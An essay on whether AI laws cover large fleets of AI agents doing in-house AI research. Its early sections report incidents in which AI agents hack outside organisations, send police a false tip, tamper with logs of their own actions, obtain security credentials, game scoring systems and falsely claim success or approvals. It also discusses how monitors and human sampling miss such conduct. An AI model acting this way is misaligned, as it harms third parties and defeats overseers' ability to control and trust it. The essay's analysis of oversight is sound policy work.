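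On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the police's account. The tip ended up in spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

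Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will restore access once it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The company considers these cases much less severe than some it disclosed in the summer, in which Claude models hacked three organisations during tests. A configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet while its instructions described a simulation. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single instance, which did not try to coordinate with others or hide what it had done. That is reassuring compared with OpenAI's message board. But Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

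### Tests leak as well as automated research

These incidents are strong evidence that AI research does not reliably stay contained, but weaker evidence about automated AI research in particular. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and part of what Anthropic reported in October also happened during tests. A test is the clearest case of studying a model rather than using it, so a law that exempted study and regulated use would probably have exempted OpenAI's test.

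Government testers have had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other developers' models and builds no frontier models itself. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and restricted internet access before resuming, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

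OpenAI monitored its agents' everyday work more closely than the evaluation that went wrong. Before the incident, AI monitors already covered most internal use of coding agents and many of the large training runs, but nobody had turned them on for that evaluation.

But testing alone doesn't explain the incident, since the agents learned to exchange messages and reach the internet during training. Tests are also easier to isolate than research. Someone testing whether a model can solve a puzzle can often disconnect the machine from the internet. Agents doing useful research need computing power, the company's code and software tools, and they may need the internet to read recent papers. The weak point in OpenAI's sandbox was a service the company had provided so that models could install software. The hypothetical lab would have to leave many more such openings for its 20,000 instances.

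On the other hand, those instances would be writing training code, with no request to break into anything, whereas OpenAI asked for hacking in its test, with safeguards off, on problems that may have been impossible. Outsiders would need incident rates for both kinds of work to tell which leads to containment breaches more often.

The chemical rules are an imperfect guide to containing AI research. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and had procedures to limit what came out, which is roughly what the EU means by "controlled conditions" for a chemical. But barriers that would satisfy a chemicals inspector may fail against agents that, unlike chemicals, keep looking for a way around them. Containment in AI research therefore depends much more on whether someone is watching.

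### The route through the successor model

A lab with no network connection could still affect the outside world by releasing the successor with whatever faults its training data had given it.

OpenAI's investigation shows how training can teach a model an unwanted habit. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and ways past their limits. Some received high scores for answers they reached this way, so the training strengthened the habit. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead, and the scoring system rewarded it for that.

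This was a fault in the scoring, and OpenAI has not said that another AI system caused it. But in automated AI research, AI instances write many of the tasks and grade many of the answers, and they could make the same mistake where no one checks.

The law's duties begin at release, which gives regulators and testers a chance to catch flaws that show up often. They are less likely to catch rare ones, since a lab can test for thousands of hours and see nothing, as the calculation of rare failures showed. A company may also never release the successor. It might use that model only to build the next one, and Stix and colleagues expect that some of the most capable systems will only ever be used inside the company.

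Whether faults would build up over several generations of models depends on whether the lab's checks keep missing the same kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model passes 100 new faults to its successor along with any it inherited, and that the checks remove 90% of the faults they examine. The total then settles at about 11. Now suppose that ten of every 100 new faults are of a kind the checks never catch. After five generations, the newest model has 50 faults of that kind and about ten others. The real numbers might be much lower, because a new training run can overwrite old faults and a company will look hard for anything that makes its models worse at their jobs.

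This slower route is more closely tied to automation than the escapes are, because AI instances produce the material that shapes the next model. But the evidence for it is thinner and comes more from how training works than from incidents.

### What a human scientist supplied

Apart from the American rule that requires a "technically qualified individual", the older exemptions rarely mention a supervisor, perhaps because everyone assumed a scientist would be in charge. A human scientist could judge which results looked odd or dangerous, and worked slowly enough for colleagues to notice what she was doing. She was also legally and professionally responsible for the experiment, and could refuse to continue it. When people review only a sample of the work, they keep only some of these safeguards.

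Public figures on how much AI-written work people read are hard to find. In 2025, Stix and colleagues described it as best practice for an engineer to review and approve AI-written code, but they expected the volume of code to become too large for this. OpenAI has said that it monitored "a significant majority" of its coding agents' internal use, but this refers to monitoring by AI, not by people.

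Suppose the hypothetical lab has 300 researchers and each closely examines five of the 60,000 shifts that the instances work each day. Together they check 1,500 shifts, or 2.5%. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the nonprofit Transluce. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and some agents claimed approvals they had never received. At that rate, the lab would have 1,200 such shifts a day. The researchers would see about 30 of them, enough to estimate the rate of such a common fault and look for its cause, but the work from the other 1,170 would go into the research uncorrected.

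Sampling is worse at finding rare faults. At the hypothetical rate of 4.8 harmful acts a day, a 2.5% sample would include one about every eight days. A lab could do much better by checking the riskiest work first, if it knew which work that was. With sampling, people can still learn how the fleet behaves, but they no longer control most individual decisions.

The slow pace disappears unless the company deliberately restores it. The hypothetical fleet can do 10,000 hours of work in the half hour that OpenAI's responders have to check a severe alert. Reading a sample of the work afterwards doesn't slow the fleet. But pace may be the easiest of these things to restore, because a company or a law can require delays, such as a waiting period before a new model may start doing research.

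The company is still formally responsible for what its agents do, and somebody still decides to run them. An individual scientist is much harder to hold responsible for an experiment when she has seen only a fortieth of it. She can reasonably be blamed for agreeing to run it with so little review, but her signature no longer means a qualified person has checked the work.

Most surprisingly, some of the AI agents were willing to object. Several of OpenAI's agents came across the message board, recognised that the others were doing something unethical and left. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated to attack a real company, then carried on after a second agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. In some of Anthropic's summer incidents, Claude tried to stop the task. So companies can probably train models to object more often. But the objections also need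 to reach someone who can act on them. A scientist who is ignored can take her concern to her manager, a regulator or a newspaper, whereas the objections on OpenAI's message board did not lead anyone to step in and stop the attack.

Human oversight also fell short. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't grasp how serious this was. On 27 June, according to Axios, a security alert led on-call staff to the message board, and they decided the test could continue. Automation makes supervision harder, but some of this failure was ordinary, the kind in which warnings don't reach the right person or don't seem urgent.

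### Off switches, courts and AI monitors

Companies that run their own agents control who has access and can switch everything off. This is an advantage over research on a microorganism, which nobody can recall once it has spread. OpenAI shut down its research model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic briefly paused some training and tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this kind of intervention automatically. When it spots an attempt to escape a test, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

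An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it improved those monitors with hindsight from the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic. The agents had also obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's security tools, which is a reason to keep monitors out of reach of the systems they monitor. OpenAI says that its pause caused significant costs and delays, which a company under competitive pressure may hesitate to accept on weak evidence.

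Defenders of the exemption can also point out that a company exempt from an AI law must still obey the laws on hacking. For example, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026 under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a new section of the state's Civil Code that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company.

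It is hard to prove that anyone intended the hack. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the crime is knowingly hacking a website. The nonprofit's complaint also alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly. The Civil Code section removes a defence, but it does not obviously satisfy the knowledge requirement. A company that failed to monitor its agents might therefore be in a better legal position than one that monitored them and did nothing.

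Courts can also act only if someone knows about the harm. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only because Anthropic told them. A letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar lists questions about Anthropic's summer incidents that he says the company did not fully answer, such as whether the three incidents in the 141,006 runs it had reviewed were the only ones. People harmed by a flaw that came through a successor model would find it even harder to trace the cause. Exempt research still faces liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful and may compensate some victims, but liability is a poor substitute for containment.

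The most promising reply is that AI review may catch more than human review ever did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* illustrates the scale. At one minute per transcript, people would need about 8 million hours to read them, or roughly 4,450 years of full-time work for one person. No lab could have made that search with human reviewers. Even if a machine misses some cases, it may still find far more than people who can read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

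It is uncertain how much AI review misses. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, quoted by Gioino, called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". The agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions. A monitor that is a copy of the model it monitors may share its blind spots. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in pre-release tests that several properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are also weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

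For a fleet of 20,000 instances, AI review is still clearly better than human review of a 2.5% sample alone, and a lab can use both. People can check everything the AI monitor flags and a random sample of what it passes, which gives them some idea of what it misses. The monitor can't take responsibility for the experiment, so someone at the lab has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable and be able to stop the work when there are more.

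## How current AI laws treat models used for in-house research

Whether any law requires someone at the hypothetical lab to make that decision depends on where the lab operates, how much it earns and, in the European Union, how a court would interpret a few untested clauses.

The lab in the original example has no customers and so, presumably, almost no revenue. Several laws that don't apply to this lab would apply to a large company that already sells AI models and runs the same 20,000 instances for the same 90 days, even though the work is identical and most of the danger is the same.

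### The AI Act's rules on research and own use

The EU AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many different systems. The Act applies to a system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, mentions only placing on the market. The Act might therefore cover a system that a lab's researchers use in-house but not the model inside it.

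Six provisions matter most for in-house research.

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 3(11) | Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union" |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone markets it or puts it into service |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts systems and models that a developer made and put into service only for scientific research and development |
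| Article 3(63) | Excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market |
| Recital 25 | Keeps other systems used for research under the Act, and separates scientific from product-oriented research |
| Recital 97 | Counts a model as marketed once its developer builds it into a system in service, but frees some models used in "purely internal processes" |

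Recitals are the numbered explanations in a law's preamble. EU courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article.

### The argument that in-house use triggers the Act

Pistillo begins with Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU. The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product rules suggest it means making something available. The definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company. So if a company gives its staff in Dublin a coding agent it built for them, it has put the agent into service for its own use, and the Act applies to that system.

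The Act also covers companies outside the Union when people in the Union use their system's output, for example when a lab runs its research system in California and sends the results to colleagues in Europe. If the lab has no staff in Europe, the Act probably doesn't apply on this basis. The Act's examples of output are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so it would be a big stretch to count the successor model as the fleet's output and apply the Act to the fleet once Europeans use the successor.

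Even if the Act covers the lab's system, the lab may have few duties under it. The heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and operating critical infrastructure, but not writing training code. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

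Whether the Act covers the model matters far more. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that today's frontier models exceed.

Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to argue that the model is covered. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. A model can't do much research without tools and access to the company's code and chips, and once it has them it is part of an AI system. On this reading, the lab placed its model on the market when it first gave the instances tools and set them to work, although no customer has ever seen the model.

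He adds that the alternative would be odd, because the Act would cover a narrow in-house system built on a weak model but not a much more capable general-purpose model also used in-house. This is a fair point, but legislators sometimes leave such gaps. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are also lighter in some ways than its duties for systems, so legislators may have meant to treat the two differently.

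Kwon and Casper accept the argument from Recital 97 that building a model into a working system counts as placing it on the market. But they also expect regulators to receive only a high-level safety framework for models that stay inside the company, because the EU's code of practice requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. If the Recital 97 argument holds, the detailed report would seem to be due for those models too.

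### How much the research exemptions cover

Article 2(8) exempts research on a model before anyone markets it or puts it into service. The lab could claim this exemption because the successor is still in training, and Pistillo accepts that argument for the successor. But the 20,000 instances are running an earlier model, which the lab put to work when the 90 days began. The same work can therefore be exempt research on one model and regulated use of another.

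It is also unclear how much of the successor's development Article 2(8) exempts. Pistillo thinks the exemption could cover everything from the first plans to the last stage of training, or only part of it.

For models that the Act covers, the code of practice calls for companies to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development, and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If the large company intends to sell the successor, it would therefore have to consider some of the successor's risks during the 90 days, even though Article 2(8) appears to exempt that period. If the lab never sells the successor, it may never have to consider those risks.

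Article 2(6) could also exempt the earlier model, but it covers a model or system only if the developer made it specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. Under Recital 25, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, any other AI system used for research "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation", so a general-purpose coding agent doesn't become exempt when a researcher uses it.

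Suppose 19,000 of the lab's instances build the successor, and the other 1,000 study how models learn to deceive. If they all work in one system, that system has two purposes and fails the "sole purpose" test. The lab could move the 1,000 into a separate system built only to study deception, but they would still run on a general-purpose model. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", Pistillo suggests that a purpose-built system might be enough, but he leaves the question open.

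### Flawed study models and better training methods

The AI Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo therefore borrows REACH's two tests, the scale of the research and its purpose.

His best examples of scientific research are "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, then tested whether the behaviour survived ordinary safety training. In another, researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective and tested whether auditors could discover it. This work can take place in a closed laboratory, and nobody intends to sell the flawed models.

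He also gives examples from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. In one, OpenAI trained small models with a very outdated design, similar to GPT-2's, and forced most of their weights to zero so that researchers could follow the computations more easily. The results may be useful one day, but they weren't needed for any product.

His examples of product-oriented research are a reinforcement-learning method that fixes weaknesses in a company's current systems and a way to get more work out of its chips. The fleet's work is much closer to these examples. It takes 43.2 million agent-hours, far beyond laboratory scale, and its purpose is to build a better model. Because the large company sells its models, I think its fleet's work counts as product-oriented research.

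The lab with no customers has a better case. If it has no plans to sell anything, it can describe the successor as the result of an experiment, and only the scale test clearly counts against it. That test is a weak basis for a decision, because Article 2(6) mentions purpose and not scale, and a court would have to take the limit from a law about chemicals. Pistillo himself raises the Large Hadron Collider as a reason to doubt the test. An earlier version of his argument, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), accepts that the Commission may decide to include AI research on that scale in the exemption.

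A court could instead borrow from the EU's data protection law, whose preamble says scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. That description doesn't mention scale, and the fleet's work would easily fit it.

The purpose test has its own problem, because nobody can be sure in advance what research will be used for. Suppose a few instances of a model discover a new way for models to learn, the lab publishes it as general science, and a year later another company builds its next product on it. Research that looked scientific when the lab did it would now look product-oriented. A court would presumably judge it by what the lab intended at the time, and most of the evidence of that intent would come from the lab.

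### The argument that in-house models stay outside the Act

Many companies will have had different advice. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), by the law firm Weil, answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally.

Recital 97 also exempts a developer's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it only for internal work that isn't essential to anything it provides to others, and the model doesn't affect people's rights. This exclusion comes after the sentence that Pistillo relies on and applies "in any case", which suggests that it prevails even when the company has built the model into a working system.

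Weil gives two examples of how the Act treats models used inside a company. When a financial company's staff use a model to produce investment recommendations for clients, the Act treats the model as marketed because the service depends on it, even though clients never use it directly. A model that helps employees draft internal reports is not treated as marketed.

The Commission's guidelines contain the same conditions. Their relevant example of placing a model on the market, reproduced in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, is using it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites the words about internal processes to support his reading and mentions the recital's exclusion only in a footnote. The full example supports his reading less, because its conditions imply that some internal use doesn't count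 as placing a model on the market.

Under this reading, the lab with no customers has a strong case for exemption, because it provides nothing to anyone that its model could be essential for. But it could accidentally fail to meet the second condition. If an instance escaped and read strangers' private messages, the model would have affected people's rights, and the lab might learn only then that it had owed duties all along.

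The large company has a weaker case. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and a company that works this way would struggle to argue that the model is inessential to its products. It could reply that the fleet is only helping to create a future product, whereas Weil's financial company uses its model to serve clients every day. "Providing" a product may not include inventing it. I doubt a court would accept this if the successor went on sale a few weeks after the 90 days ended, but the wording does not rule it out.

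A more technical objection is that the lab's model may not legally be a general-purpose AI model at all, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) analyzes the Act's definitions and concludes that unreleased research models fall into a structural gap. Pistillo would answer that the model reached the market when the lab built it into a working system. But the sentence in Recital 97 that he relies on applies to "the provider of a general-purpose AI model", so both arguments depend on what one already assumes about whether the lab's model legally counts as one.

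The exclusion is also ambiguous about what counts as using a model "for" research. A lab uses a model for research when it trains a prototype to test it, and also when it has a finished model write code for the next one. The adjacent words "development or prototyping" suggest that legislators had prototype testing in mind, but they didn't limit the exclusion to it.

Under both readings, the Act probably covers the large company whose in-house model helps make what it sells. They differ mainly over the lab with no customers. I think the exclusion in Recital 97 is the stronger argument there, because it deals with internal use directly. Pistillo notes elsewhere that recitals can't override articles. That limits both readings, since neither the rule about building a model into a system nor the exclusion for internal processes appears in an article. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by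 It*, Andrš (2026) sensibly advises companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they only use it internally.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission could reduce much of this uncertainty. In January 2026, it announced that it would write guidance on several parts of the Act during the year. According to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026), people affected by the Act had also asked for more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical product development. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* identifies these exemptions as Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

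The Commission's guidance on the research exemptions doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission has published other documents in the meantime, including draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May. If the guidance does come, it may deal mostly with medicine and leave AI companies to argue by analogy. It also wouldn't bind the courts.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

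Some of the requests concern the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

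The AI Office can question OpenAI and Anthropic about the models they sell in Europe, so the requests don't show that the Commission agrees with Pistillo. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act but that companies may not have to report future incidents. One of the models involved in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now a public product. The Act would be much harder to apply to an incident that involved only an unreleased research model at a lab with nothing on the market.

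### California's duties for internal use

The American state laws are clearer about internal use, partly because legislators wrote them later and with internal use in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a model that a company keeps retraining in-house can pass the threshold without being released.

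SB 53 has no general exemption for research, but its definition of "deploy" has a similar effect. Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party, and sharing it with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A company must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, so running the 20,000 instances in-house doesn't trigger that duty, however long they run.

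Other duties do apply to models used in-house. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must review its assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report concerns.

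Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". It could refer to how long a company uses a model, how many instances it runs, how closely it connects the model to its other systems or how much it relies on the results. The fleet is extensive by any of these measures. The lack of a definition matters more for a company whose staff gradually go from testing a checkpoint to relying on it, because the company may never make a specific decision that could include the review.

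The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day. By March the system may be far more capable, though each change was too small to report. Model instances that alter their own tools and software could make many such changes in a week.

If the lab started its project the day after it sent one quarterly summary, its fleet could finish all 43.2 million agent-hours before the next was due. The summaries also don't include the evidence behind them, and the law gives the state no independent way to check what a company tells it.

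The duties on internal use cover only catastrophic risks, roughly those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harmful acts in the earlier calculation, such as deleting another team's data, are far less serious. Even if 432 of them occurred in 90 days, the company could still truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe.

Incident reporting has similar limits. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fleet works 7.2 million agent-hours in 15 days. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show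 a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that tampered with their own logs might qualify, but an agent that sent a false tip to the police probably wouldn't.

The duties on internal use also apply only to "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The lab with no customers doesn't qualify unless a company with enough revenue owns it. It would still have to report critical incidents, and to publish a transparency report if it released the model. But it could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on the fleet without having to send the state a summary of the risks.

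### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same rules on internal use as California's law. It also leaves "extensively" undefined and requires quarterly summaries without the underlying evidence. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, during which the fleet would do 1.44 million agent-hours of work. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the act comparable to California's.

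New York adds a register. A large developer must file a statement with a state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper emphasise that a regulator can't question a company it has never heard of, and the register solves that problem. The state would still not know how many instances the company runs or what they do. The law also excludes models that a company develops, deploys and operates entirely outside New York.

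The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a lab with no customers more easily. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for purposes such as training or developing that same model. Copies of a model used to build a different model would therefore arguably have counted as deployed. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and replaced the spending test with a revenue test. A spending test suits in-house research better because a lab can do a great deal of it without earning any revenue.

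Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, effective at the start of 2027. Huxiu notes that the law explicitly names development as a trigger for obligations, though its main disclosure duties depend on deployment. It covers in-house work indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and annual outside audits.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois audits as the first annual independent audits that any state requires of large frontier developers. They begin in 2028, so a company's internal fleet of AI systems that runs in 2027 will have finished before the first one. The audits could reduce the weakness that Kwon and Casper found in the other two laws, where regulators have to take a company's summary on trust. How much they help will depend on whether auditors examine the fleet itself or only check that the company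 followed its own written framework.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and China's rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

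Of the research exemptions in these AI laws, this one comes closest to a containment condition. It depends only on whether the work could affect people's rights, regardless of how large the research is or whether anyone will sell the result. A test on a machine with no outside connection would normally stay exempt. The exemption probably would not cover a model that practises on live websites, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

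The fleet might fall outside the exemption even without such a risk. The lab has made its model available to its own researchers, who use it every day, and the article doesn't require outsiders to have access. A government could reply that the phrase means available to the public.

The convention poses little risk to the lab either way, because it binds only the states that ratify it and lets each state choose how to deal with risks from private companies. A government could comply through existing laws that don't mention research fleets.

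China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have the simplest rule. They apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The measures therefore don't cover the lab's fleet, whatever its size, or the large company's fleet if the company uses this model only in-house. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data and network security, still apply.

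If either of them later offers the successor to the Chinese public, the measures also cover how it was developed during the 90 days. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources and to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. A provider whose AI instances wrote ten million training examples would have to be able to defend them, though it might have read only a few thousand. Of these rules, Article 7 comes closest to dealing with faults that pass from one model to the next, but it applies only if the company releases the successor to the public in China.

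### Results for the 20,000 instances

The table assumes that the fleet runs in early 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are in force, and that both the lab and the company have staff in each place.

| Law | Lab with no customers | Large company that sells AI models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Pistillo's reading | Covered, unless its work counts as purely scientific | Covered |
| EU AI Act, contrary reading | Not covered, unless the model affects people's rights | Probably covered, because its products depend on the model |
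| California SB 53 | Must report critical incidents, but has no duties on internal use | Framework, review before extensive internal use, regular summaries and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No duties on internal use | Much the same as in California, plus registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably no duties on internal use | Assessment of risks from internal use, with outside audits from 2028 |
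| Council of Europe convention | No direct duties; depends on national law | No direct duties; depends on national law |
| China's 2023 measures | Not covered | Not covered until it offers the successor to the public in China |

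## Ways to redraw the research exemption

In most places, the hypothetical lab can run its 20,000 instances for 90 days with few or no regulatory obligations. Legislators, researchers and companies have suggested at least six ways to treat such work, from leaving the exemption alone to banning the work. Three tests help compare them: whether a rule covers the lab's instances, whether it spares a small university team, and whether a company could avoid it by relabelling the work or splitting it up.

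Suppose the university team downloads an openly available model and runs ten instances of it for 90 days to help write the training code for a small model of its own. That comes to 21,600 agent-hours, one two-thousandth of the fleet's total. AI helps build AI in both cases, so a rule that treats them differently has to depend on something else, such as the amount of work, the model's abilities or who runs it.

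### Punishing harm and leaving research alone

The simplest option is to keep the exemption and regulate only harmful uses or outcomes. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) comes close to this view. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, is cautious about new regulation, and would by default rely on the existing laws of each industry that uses AI.

Defenders of rules that target harm, rather than AI development, can make a strong case. A law against hacking applies to a company's agents whether the company calls their work research, testing or production, so nobody has to define research and the company gains nothing by relabelling the work. Legislators know what serious harm looks like, but they have trouble predicting which features of AI development will cause it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives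 the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below that threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A rule about harm would not have gone out of date so fast. Researchers who study how models fail also need freedom to experiment, and a rule against dangerous experiments may block the ones that would explain the danger.

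Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 that also focused on outcomes. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. A test of imminent risk would rarely apply to the hypothetical fleet, because a model that writes training code for an unreleased successor may be dangerous in the long run without putting anyone in imminent danger.

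The main weakness of regulating harm is that it comes late. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that liability would make companies slower to release models but leave in-house use untouched, on the grounds that in-house use doesn't harm anyone directly. But in-house use can do direct harm. In July, after the post came out in about June, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the main model involved was unreleased. The post's other point still holds, that an AI system that does the research can shape its successor's goals. A court that waits for the successor to hurt someone may therefore be too late to correct the cause.

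Amodei also rejects the idea that "liability is enough alone to ensure safety" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) and wants regulation as well. Lorica himself makes exceptions: he would support security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and independent evaluators with access to those models. With those additions, his position differs noticeably from the current exemption.

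A legislator could also keep a law based on use and broaden its definition of use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Using a model to design the next one could be one of those risky uses.

### Exempting a model only while researchers study it

A law that exempts research on AI models would need to distinguish studying a model from using it. It could borrow Judge Newman's version of this distinction from patent law and end the exemption once a lab relied on the model's work.

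*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a temporary version of this rule. A company could test a new checkpoint for safety immediately but couldn't use it for anything else until a fixed number of days had passed. Further training of the checkpoint's own weights wouldn't count as use. A permanent version would apply the duties of use whenever the company used the checkpoint for anything other than safety testing or further training of its weights.

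An auditor would need records to see where the line was. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a logging system that was designed for a different purpose but would supply many of these records. For each in-house job that runs a model, the log would record the model, the account that used it, the chip time, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs the model launched. An auditor could use the log to follow the fleet's code and training data into the successor, and for the 20,000 instances the answer would be clear within a day.

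The rule is much harder on the university. Its ten instances write code that the team relies on, so they count as in use, as do the fleet and an astronomer's galaxy-sorting model. Exempting weaker models would be the obvious fix, and annawang includes an absolute floor on capabilities to keep harmless models out. But openly available models keep improving, so unless the floor rises too, the team could cross it by downloading this year's model instead of last year's.

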